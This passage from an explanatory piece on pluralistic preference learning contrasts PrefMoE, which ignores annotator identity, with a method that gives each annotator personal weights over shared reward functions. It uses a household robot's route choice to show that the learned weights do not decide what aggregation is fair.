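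PrefMoE allows the standard of judgement to vary with the behaviour, but not with the annotator. The network's input does not include who gave each answer, so the model makes the same prediction for two annotators even when they disagree about a pair, and it would not separate the fourth member of the household from the other three.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that does use identities. It learns a small set of shared reward functions and gives each annotator n a personal set of weights:

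Rₙ = wₙ₁ · V₁ + wₙ₂ · V₂ + …

If V₁ were speed and V₂ distance from people, three members of the household would put most of their weight on speed and the fourth on distance. The relative sizes of a person's weights describe what that person wants, and their overall size serves as β.

The robot would then know that three people want route X and one wants route Z, but it can take only one route per trip. The household could vote, take turns or settle on the side streets, and the learned weights don't determine which of these is fair.
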